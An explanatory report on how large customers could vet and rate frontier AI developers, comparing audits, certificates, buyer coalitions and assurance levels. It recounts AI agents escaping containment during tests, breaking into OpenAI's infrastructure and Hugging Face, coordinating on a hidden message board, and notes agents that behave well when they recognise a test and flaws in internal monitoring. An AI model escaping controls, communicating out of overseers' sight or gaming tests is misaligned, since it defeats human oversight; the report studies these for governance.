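# How large customers can rate and vet AI developers, and when such ratings have leverage

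## What it means for customers to rate an AI developer

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and banks, hospitals, retailers and government departments pay to use them. Customer rating of AI developers is the idea that these buyers could judge how safely each developer works, pool what they learn, and buy less from the developers that do badly. The idea is new in AI, where people still use its terms loosely, but it is old in other industries. Oil companies judge the tankers they charter, and American employers grade the hospitals that treat their staff.

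### The main terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best models on a wide range of capability tests. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Google DeepMind, that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of an existing one. A travel agency that uses another company's model on its booking page is not a frontier AI developer, because it has little control over the model's basic behaviour. A large customer is an organisation that buys enough AI to negotiate terms with the developer, such as a bank with a contract covering all its staff. A small law office is not a large customer, because it has to accept the standard terms or go without.

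Vetting is a buyer's decision about whether a supplier is acceptable for a given use. A bank might let a developer's model summarise internal documents but not move money. A rating is a score or grade that several buyers can use to compare suppliers. If three developers hold a B, a C and an F, the bank and a hospital group can use the same grades but set different minimums.

An audit checks a supplier's practices against stated criteria, with access to evidence that is not public. An auditor might read a developer's internal incident log and interview its engineers to find out whether the company followed its published safety policy. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) explains that certification often follows an audit and gives a company formal recognition that it meets a particular standard. A buyer learns from a security certificate that the developer passed,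 but usually not by how much.

### From evidence to changed behaviour

Customers' ratings can change how an AI developer works only if five conditions hold. First, someone needs evidence about the developer's practices, such as test results, incident records, security arrangements and the documents behind release decisions. Second, an inspector has to check that evidence, because the developer supplies most of it and has an incentive to present itself well. Third, someone has to turn the findings into a score that a purchasing department can use without a staff of AI researchers. Fourth, a contract has to attach a consequence to the score, such as a restriction on use, a deadline for repairs or the end of the deal. Fifth, that consequence has to be worse for the developer than changing its practices.

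The garment trade has a working example. After a fire in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in 2013, both in Bangladesh, Western retailers set up two schemes, described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). American retailers, including the Gap, formed an alliance that wrote safety standards for its members to put into their supply contracts and sent inspectors to the factories. European retailers such as H&M went further with an accord whose safety commitments an outside arbitrator could enforce. Its governing board included trade union representatives.

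Vetting can also fail when good evidence has no consequences. In 1994, internal auditors at Barings, a British bank, warned that the trader Nick Leeson ran both the Singapore trading operation and the office that recorded his trades. Management was slow to act, and the bank collapsed the next year under about £827 million of concealed losses. In an October 2026 article for companies that buy AI, Observer used the case to argue that verification needs enforcement.

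Theory gives a reason to expect the same of AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, chooses its own safety spending, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly, so the provider earns a return on its safety spending only through the fees. Because the fees reflect only part of the value of that spending, the provider may spend too little. The firms already know the provider's safety spending when they negotiate, so a rating that only informed buyers would not correct the shortfall, and the contract would need a term that did. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice. It excludes catastrophic risks, for which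 the case for relying on fees alone looks even weaker.

### Rating the product and rating the developer

A buyer can ask two different questions. The first is whether a model works safely in the buyer's own business, and most ordinary advice to purchasers concerns this one. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026), for example, recommends that customers request the results of safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and check that the testing matches the intended use. A model that passed tests as a consumer chatbot may be unfit to support healthcare decisions.

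The other question is whether the company behind the model tests, secures and controls everything it builds, including models it has not released. This question requires different evidence. A rater would want to know who can block a release, how the company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), what its internal models are allowed to do, and how quickly an engineer's worrying observation reaches someone with authority.

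Brundage and colleagues argue that the whole company is the most important thing for auditors to examine, and they call the mistake of examining only part of it "abstraction error". One form is portfolio blindness, which arises because a developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, variants tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Another form concerns security. A company can protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but guard its weights poorly, and a thief could then run the stolen model without those protections. Product ratings also age quickly. A developer can change the filters or add a tool without changing the model, and last month's test results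 then no longer describe what the customer is using.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company kept for internal use was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), says about 1,200 AI agents escaped, roughly 95 percent of them running the internal model. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked.

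So a bank that had tested OpenAI's products that month, thoroughly and with the right methods, could have correctly given them a good mark and still learned almost nothing about the problem. It would have been helped by information about the company that does not show up in a product test. According to OpenAI's account, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

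Investigating AI agents' behaviour takes a good deal of access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this at OpenAI with help from the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked on site over a total of six days, mostly on events within a single week.

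Other AI developers have had incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its agents had also broken into companies during tests, after engineers mistakenly gave them internet access. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed out those tests ran without the safeguards it applies to models on general release. That is a fair defence of the product, but it doesn't settle how customers should rate the developer. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

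A customer depends on the developer for more than the model it tested. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model, which matters to anyone who had planned around Astra. The habits that let a warning from May go unappreciated in July could also delay the response to a fault in a product. A purchasing manager might still reply that no customer was hurt and that a buyer's job is to look after its own deployment. This is partly right, because product vetting is cheaper and catches the failures most likely to affect the buyer.

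### Buyers beside regulators, insurers and investors

Tomei and colleagues list purchasing as one of four market mechanisms that could govern AI. Insurers spread and price risk. Auditors and certifiers reveal information. Purchasers set standards that suppliers must meet to win business. Investors carry out due diligence, examining a company before they fund it. All four mechanisms depend on reliable information about AI systems, so the paper's main practical proposal is standardised disclosure by developers. A customer rating scheme combines auditing and purchasing, because customers use audit findings to decide where to spend their money.

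The paper includes a simple formula that helps to show how a rating could move a purchase. The risk-adjusted value of an AI investment is

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it might vary), and λ is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects £10 million from an AI project with a standard deviation of £8 million, and its λ is 0.5. The project is worth £6 million to it. If a trustworthy rating let the bank cut its estimate of the standard deviation to £4 million, the same project would be worth £8 million, and the well-rated developer would be easier to choose. But E(X) counts only the buyer's own returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and those leave the sum unchanged unless a law, a lawsuit or a contract brings the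 cost back to the buyer.

Tomei and colleagues argue that purchasers can shape suppliers, citing the American military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and detailed rules for its contractors, and Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing terms cover suppliers' labour conditions and environmental practices. They concede that the cost of meeting such rules can keep smaller firms out of the market. Their case studies illustrate the argument more than they test it. Zoom, for instance, hired outside security auditors after heavy criticism of its video service and then strengthened its encryption, but this example doesn't show how much the auditors added to what the criticism would have achieved anyway.

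Clark and Hadfield note that companies such as Nike, Apple and Walmart already write standards on workplace safety and child labour into contracts with suppliers in countries where the state regulates poorly. The buyer may hire an outside monitor to check compliance, and it can punish a breach with a fine or by ending the contract. For AI, Clark and Hadfield instead propose "regulatory markets", in which private regulators would compete to sell their services to AI companies. A government would decide what outcomes the regulators must achieve and would require the companies to buy their services. Clark and Hadfield object to self-regulation because it lacks political accountability. The same objection applies to a scheme run by customers, who would choose standards that affect everybody but answer for them only to their own shareholders or members.

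Unlike a buyer, a regulator can also compel a developer to act, even one that sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing products at all. Insurers are good at making a precaution a condition of cover, as they did with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but they can only price risks that can be measured. Investors have most influence when a company needs capital, and they consider returns as well as risks. A buyer's influence is narrower but more regular, because contracts come up for renewal and the buyer can then negotiate for things that no law yet requires.

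### The October 2026 proposal to the largest buyers

American law on AI safety is still patchy. According to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026), the federal approach relies largely on voluntary safeguards, and several bills that would require audits and incident reporting have not passed Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers have also agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advises companies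 to make independent assessment part of procurement now, without waiting for regulators.

The October article in Observer goes further and proposes that the largest customers act together rather than each alone. It followed an open letter of 13 October in which about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The article says such a body is unlikely to come soon. It proposes instead that major banks, health systems and retailers agree on common minimum requirements, within the limits of antitrust law, and write them into their next round of AI contracts. Vendors would have to supply independent test results relevant to the intended use, give access to evidence after an incident, and fix the problem when agreed controls fail. Customers would continue using a system only if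 the vendor met these terms, and could suspend a deployment while the vendor fixed a problem. Smaller companies would benefit without negotiating, because vendors would build to the common terms.

The proposal can build on existing efforts, including AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that independent auditors check, and PACT AI, a group of AI-using companies, insurers and others concerned with verification. It also calls for an agreed definition of an AI incident and a shared, anonymised record of what goes wrong. Banks have kept such a record of their operational losses since 2002 through an association called ORX, and it now holds more than a million events.

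Observer's October article credits buyers with more leverage than anyone else. Its June article, *The New Front Line of A.I. Governance Is Procurement* (2026), described purchasing departments as being at the mercy of a few vendors, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accounting for 88 percent of companies' use of large language models. Both may be accurate, the June article about a company negotiating alone and the October article about a group of buyers that has not yet formed.

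The proposed terms also leave a gap for failures inside the developer's own research systems. Most of them, including test results "relevant to the intended deployment," provide evidence about a product, and in July there was no customer deployment to test or suspend. The closest term is the right to evidence after an incident, which would apply only if the contract counted such a failure as an incident.

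## How companies vet AI suppliers today

Large companies vet AI suppliers mostly with procedures they built for ordinary software. For example, if a bank wants an AI agent (a program that can take actions as well as answer questions) to handle complaints and issue refunds, its purchasing, security, legal and risk staff will each examine the supplier before the bank signs. They will mainly look for ways the agent could hurt the bank or its customers, because that is their job.

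### From first request to periodic review

Vetting starts with intake, when the department that wants an AI agent explains what the agent will do and which data it will handle. The National Law Review advises customers to make a detailed inventory at this point, including whether artificial data could replace real records and whether they can get their prompts back if they change supplier.

The bank then assigns a risk tier, which determines how much checking follows. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, suggested criteria to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends that banks consider the agent's authority over transactions, its access to sensitive data, its autonomy, and how easily staff could reverse its actions.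 A tool that summarises meeting notes would probably be assigned a low tier and the refund agent a high one.

A company's intake process reviews only the AI tools that someone requests, so it can miss AI features added to products the company already has under contract. In March 2026 techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, held a half-day workshop for suppliers, purchasing staff, lawyers and risk managers. Its *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* reports that AI features regularly go live in existing products this way, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge.

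Next, a supplier in a high tier receives a security questionnaire. *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* (Braidwood, 2026) offers buyers more than 80 questions, matched to the main security standards and the EU's AI Act. The bank also collects certificates, so it can rely on outside auditors for checks that each customer would otherwise have to do itself.

Meanwhile, lawyers work on the contract. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) treats data rights as the most consequential terms in an AI agreement, and recommends that the supplier not train models on the customer's data or prompts without the customer's consent. The contract should also define which model the customer is buying and how the supplier may update it. Some buyers will want a right to audit the supplier.

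Then the bank tests the agent in its own setting. AIUC describes a division of labour that banks already use for other risks. The department that will own the agent records its purpose, controls and test results. A separate team challenges the risk tier, test plan and pass marks, and internal audit checks that the controls work. The bank brings in outside assessors if its own staff lack the skill, independence or access.

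Besides any yearly review, AIUC recommends a new review whenever the supplier changes the model version or safety settings, the agent gains a new tool or wider permissions, or a serious incident occurs. The bank can usually limit this review to the controls that the change affects. But Observer noted in June that a few dominant suppliers can change their products without negotiating. A bank without a right to advance notice may therefore have to retest an agent that is already dealing with its customers.

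Participants in techUK's workshop said that buyers rarely request model cards, the documents in which developers summarise what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. They said the main reason was that most purchasing staff don't know how to interpret them. A half-day workshop cannot establish how common the problem is, but the participants included both buyers and suppliers.

### What the certificates and questionnaires check

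The SOC 2 report is the certificate that business software buyers see most often. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months, using evidence such as access lists and records of system changes. The customer can read about any failures the auditor found. Because the audit covers the handling of data and computer systems, a developer could earn a clean SOC 2 report while selling a model that gives users dangerous help.

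ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and that staff follow them. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) comes from the audit firm Schellman, the first certifier that the American accreditation body ANAB approved for this standard. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence certifiers need (EVS, *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, 2025). But ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company can conform to it by identifying a risk, deciding to accept it, and documenting and reviewing that decision.

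The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a more detailed list. According to Braidwood, the first version of its AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 domains. An accompanying questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, turns the controls into questions for suppliers. In October 2025 the Alliance added a public programme with two levels. A supplier reaches the first by assessing itself and the second through an audit, so a buyer needs to know the supplier's level before relying on it. In its guidance for auditing AI customers, the Alliance advises auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits.

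Hospitals can vet AI health products using a model card designed by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). CHAI is a non-profit whose members include more than 200 health systems, according to a presentation by Orr-Ewing (2025), its director of strategy and policy. On the card, which is often compared to a nutrition label, the supplier describes the product's intended use, known risks and limits, and measured performance. Becker's Hospital Review's *12 health systems back AI ‘nutrition labels’* reports that CHAI and the technology firm Avanade set up a registry where hospitals can look up the cards early in a purchase. Kaiser Permanente, Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai are among its backers.

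CHAI had planned a national network of laboratories to vet AI products before hospitals used them. It has since scrapped the network, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. A hospital can still compare suppliers' descriptions of their products on a common form, but it has to find its own way to check those descriptions.

### AIUC-1 requirement by requirement

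AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers an AI product's behavior in more depth. Its July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Certification applies to a specific agent system, such as the bank's refund agent with its particular tools and permissions.

Requirement D003 covers tool calls, the agent's requests to other software, such as the payment system. The company should restrict the agent to approved functions, validate the details of each call before it runs, cap transactions, and log every call. An auditor would look at the configuration that authorises the tools, the cap settings, and the log. Human approval for sensitive operations is optional.

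Under requirement D004, outside testers try to defeat these controls at least every three months. They attempt to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't, open restricted data, or make a decision outside its role. Their report records the pass mark, the findings, the fixes and the result of any retest. The bank then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Other requirements follow the same pattern of safeguard and test. Testers check every quarter whether the agent follows hostile instructions, produces harmful output or invents facts. The company must have plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly errors, and name a person in charge of each. It must also decide which changes need formal approval, such as a new model or a ten percent shift in test performance.

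A certified agent can still lack some safeguards, because AIUC treats some whole requirements as optional. These include human review of high-risk outputs (C007) and a way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent (C009). A bank that wants its staff to be able to stop a refund halfway should check which optional requirements the certificate covers.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC first helps the applicant find and close gaps, then tests the agent against realistic attacks, and an outside firm does the audit. Schellman, one of those firms and Sigman's employer, says there are thousands of test scenarios. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. It therefore prepares, tests and certifies applicants against a standard it wrote. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance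 providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

Insurance gives the standard a second use. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) reports that insurers are writing cover against AIUC-1. To set a price, though, an insurer needs more than a pass. Kevin Schawinski, the head of the AI governance company Modulos (2026), argues that insurers have to know how often a system fails and what each failure costs. Suppose the bank's agent issues two million refunds a year, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and loses £80 on each mistake. The expected loss is

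2,000,000 × 0.0001 × £80 = £16,000 a year

Quarterly tests can help an insurer estimate that failure rate, but not the chance that a developer's unreleased models will break into another company, as OpenAI's did in July.

### The risks that purchasing checks miss

AI safety researchers worry most about four things that a refund agent's certificate barely covers: models with dangerous capabilities, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend (misaligned behaviour), theft of model weights, and developers' internal use of powerful unreleased models. Developers address much of this in safety policies they write themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it studied all set thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, replicating autonomously, or automating AI research. The developers commit to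 testing whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, to guarding its weights more closely and restricting how people can use it. One developer's framework from August 2025, in a copy held by METR (2025), also covers unreleased models, with provisions for encrypting weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff, and protecting against insider threats.

The instruments that customers use overlap with these policies only in places.

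| Instrument | Dangerous capabilities | Misaligned behaviour | Theft of weights | Internal use of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No | No | Partly, through general IT security | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the company's own risk process covers them | Only if the company's own risk process covers it | Only if the company's own risk process covers it | Only if the company puts it in scope |
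| Cloud Security Alliance matrix and questionnaire | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, as a security risk | Not directly |
| AIUC-1 | Partly, through guardrails against misuse | Partly, when an agent exceeds its permissions | Partly, through security of the deployed system | No |
| CHAI model card | No | No | No | No |
| Developers' own safety policies | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Of the instruments customers use, AIUC-1 comes closest to what a rater of AI developers would want. Two of its requirements concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. A company meets them by implementing or documenting guardrails, which are filters and refusals built around the model. The rater would also want to know what the model can do without guardrails, since they would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

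The quarterly tests should catch some misaligned behaviour, such as an agent regularly overstepping its permissions. They are less likely to catch an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and none of the 51 requirements addresses this. AIUC also advises banks to rely on records of what an agent did rather than on its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. That is sensible for reconstructing how an agent issued a wrong refund, but the reasoning is more useful for investigating why agents broke out of a test. METR's team examined such reasoning at OpenAI after the July break-in.

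AIUC-1 covers frontier developers mainly through requirement E006, under which a company that deploys an agent must carry out due diligence on the supplier of the underlying model. The suggested criteria include data handling, protection of personal information, security measures and legal compliance, but not tests for dangerous capabilities or controls on internal models. A company could therefore complete its due diligence on OpenAI or Anthropic without learning who can block a release.

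AIUC recommends two layers of assurance. Companies that supply models would make common disclosures and undergo shared assessments, and customers would separately review each deployment. AIUC thinks neither layer can replace the other. Purchasing departments have made much more progress on deployment reviews.

### What buyers weigh

Companies want to buy more AI, though many are still struggling to make it work. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, cites a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents from the same year. Only 22 percent of organisations had spread AI across several business units or put it first in their planning, yet 85 percent of the heads of business functions planned to increase their spending. These figures cover adoption and budgets, not how buyers rank a developer's safety practices against price or capability. They suggest, however,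 that a purchasing manager who wanted to reject a capable supplier over its internal conduct would face pressure from colleagues to buy quickly. Observer's June article describes the same pressure from executives.

Advice to buyers shows their priorities better. Sweeney writes about proof of results, surprise costs at renewal and the difficulty of leaving a supplier. Business Wire reports that an alliance of companies, with Mastercard's support, released a framework in October 2025 for questioning suppliers of generative AI. The framework covers privacy, intellectual property and transparency, as well as integration costs, vendor stability and room to grow. Such advice mostly treats safety as a property of the product. techUK's participants added that buyers who want more disclosure lack either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand it.

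Concern about vendor stability may be the easiest way to get buyers to examine an AI developer's internal controls. Sweeney recalls that Moody's lowered its outlook on the leading AI chipmaker when the company temporarily lost its chief executive and had no formal succession plan, and observes that few buyers had ever asked who would run their most critical supplier in a crisis. OpenAI's pause after the July break-in, for example, gave even customers that cared only about delivery dates a reason to ask how the company supervised its research agents. This concern gives buyers less reason to ask about risks that would harm only other people.

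### The first buyers' coalitions

Buyers that lack leverage or expertise on their own could pool what they have, and several groups formed in 2026 with roughly this aim. The most prominent is the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI (PACT AI), which launched that summer after what Lawfare describes as a 90-day formation process. Its executive director, Bri Treece, also co-founded Fathom, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks and benefits.

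PACT AI's members include two health systems, Denver Health and Mount Sinai Health System, and the National Retail Federation (NRF), which represents American retailers. In Denver Health's announcement (2026), Treece argues for joining on the grounds that health systems should not each have to work out how to check the AI they use on patients. NRF (2026) emphasises giving retailers a say in developing standards and policy. Companies that sell software or services for checking AI have also joined. Modulos is a founding member, as is SolasAI, which makes software for testing whether models are fair, according to MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards*. The compliance firm 360 Advanced (2026) announced in November that it was joining.

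This mix affects what the group is likely to do. PACT AI says it aims to develop and promote policy, make AI assurance a proper profession, and enlarge the market for it. A larger market would benefit the members that sell assurance whether or not any developer became safer. It could also benefit buyers, who need competent inspectors before they can insist on inspections. But none of these aims commits members to change how they buy. The founding announcements from Denver Health, the NRF and Modulos contain no common requirement for suppliers, and Observer wrote in October that the group's value would depend on whether its members adopted common requirements and kept to them.

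Health care has come closer to a common standard. In February 2026 a group of health-system executives, clinicians and technology specialists published the AI Care Standard for AI that communicates directly with patients. PatientAI Collaborative's *Nation's Leading Health Systems and Industry Experts Launch AI Care Standard™* (2026) describes ten "core pillars" and a set of audit questions about how an organisation designs, governs and monitors this communication. Hospitals could already put these questions to suppliers, but they don't have to, and the questions cover messages to patients rather than the conduct of the company that trained the model.

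Other groups bring customers and developers together. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal and tax information and buys AI for its products, convened engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business in January to discuss how to make agents trustworthy. They agreed to publish themes from their meetings, which is useful, but no developer risks losing a contract as a result. In August, Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) announced a standards initiative for business AI that describes itself as independent and governed by peers.

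The Appia Foundation has the plan most relevant to rating developers. It wants to make assessments reusable, according to BriefGlance's *Appia Foundation Launches to Forge a Standard for Verifiable AI Trust*. A customer that built a service on an assessed model would have to examine only its own additions. If the shared assessment also covered the developer's internal practices, it could fill much of the gap that purchasing departments now leave. The founding members include Mastercard, Siemens and Ericsson, according to Dawson's *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (2026). They also include OpenAI and Google, so the customers would be designing the assessment with two of the companies it would cover.

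## What a rater must be able to see

A shared assessment such as the one the Appia Foundation plans can be no better than the evidence its assessors see. To rate the developer as well as its product, they have to examine how the company works internally, and the more they see, the more the developer has to fear from leaks.

### From public documents to staff interviews

Anyone can read a developer's safety policy, its risk reports and the system cards it publishes with new models. A rater can use them to judge what the developer has promised, which risks it admits and whether its reasoning is coherent. Some of these documents are candid about failures. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. But outsiders learn of such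 a failure only if the developer finds it and chooses to publish it. Developers also have reasons to withhold information, because attackers and rivals read the same documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing and training details as examples of information the company considers commercially sensitive.

A questionnaire lets the rater choose the subject. The answers can tell the rater who may block a release or how the company guards unreleased models, and the rater can compare these written statements with later events, but the answers alone don't show that the statements are true. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A customer that had only asked for the survey result would have received the same wrong count. Questionnaires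 require the developer to give up little secrecy, since it words the answers itself and can insist on confidentiality. Follow-up questions from experts require it to disclose more. For a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR (2026) received five passages that the public did not see and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Any customer can test a model through its public interface, which exposes almost none of the developer's secrets. Such tests show how the product, with its safeguards in place, behaves with the customer's own documents and tools. But the results depend heavily on the test's design. Anthropic has warned that scores can shift with the order of multiple-choice answers, and that a model which handles a first harmful message well may fail by the fifth, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. When a model refuses,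 the tester can't always tell whether it was unable to do the task or a filter stopped it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no better access than this.

A developer can remove that ambiguity by letting testers switch the safeguards off. Testers then learn roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights. If the developer also shows them the model's written reasoning, they can check it, with some caution, for signs that the model recognised the test or considered cheating. They still learn little about how the company is run. The security risks are considerable, because testers have access to a model that criminals would like to use, and the model may itself act outside the test, as OpenAI's did in July. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access.

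Internal records such as incident reports, monitoring logs and release decisions can show a rater whether and when staff did what the policy required. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the most useful dates in METR's work at Anthropic this autumn was the day each model became available to most employees. Outsiders would not otherwise know when employees began using a model that Anthropic never released. But records can't show what nobody wrote down, and a developer may hand over only the flattering ones. Disclosure is also much riskier at this access level, because a rival could learn from training logs how to build a better model, and an attacker could learn from security logs where the defences are weak.

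Interviews and inspection of working systems can fill some of the gaps. An engineer may explain that colleagues fill in the release checklist after the release. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned and said that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. A rater who had read only those reports would have missed his opinion. Staff are less reliable as sources of measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An inspector who mistook the productivity gain for the speedup in model improvement would badly overestimate that speedup.

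Developers also worry that inspectors will take what they learn to a rival. OpenAI responded to this worry by supervising them. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Both researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, which a customer testing the public product could not have examined.

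### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
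|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an interface, with reasoning visible and filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; safety documents, incident records, samples of training logs and data on computing use; staff in several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
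| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; safety and security communications; anything else the auditors ask to examine | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

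At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements as true. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people about who reports to whom. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that one system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful for vetting a product but provides little information about the other systems the company runs.

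At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, read release checklists and escalation logs, and ask staff in different departments how decisions really get made. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. From this they might conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. They still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

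The two highest levels remove that trust in stages. At AAL-3, all of a company's activities would be in scope by default, and auditors would follow major training runs and releases as they happen. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 to withstand well-resourced cheating, for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. At that level, auditors would also inspect hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

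In January 2026, the paper recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that the higher levels might follow during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Its cost figures are rough guesses.

For customers, AAL-2 is the lowest level that supports a rating of the developer. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's main product in June would probably have missed the agents' message board. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors would at least have had access to incident records and staff, though finding the board would still have depended on sampling the right team. The price is not a major obstacle if buyers share the report, since a $1 million audit divided among 50 large customers would cost each of them $20,000.

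### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks since October 2025. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count that early work among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had different kinds of access for later reviews, so the reviews show fairly well what a rater gains from each kind.

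Anthropic published its second full report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026. The main steps in its long argument about misalignment are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the more limited kinds. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

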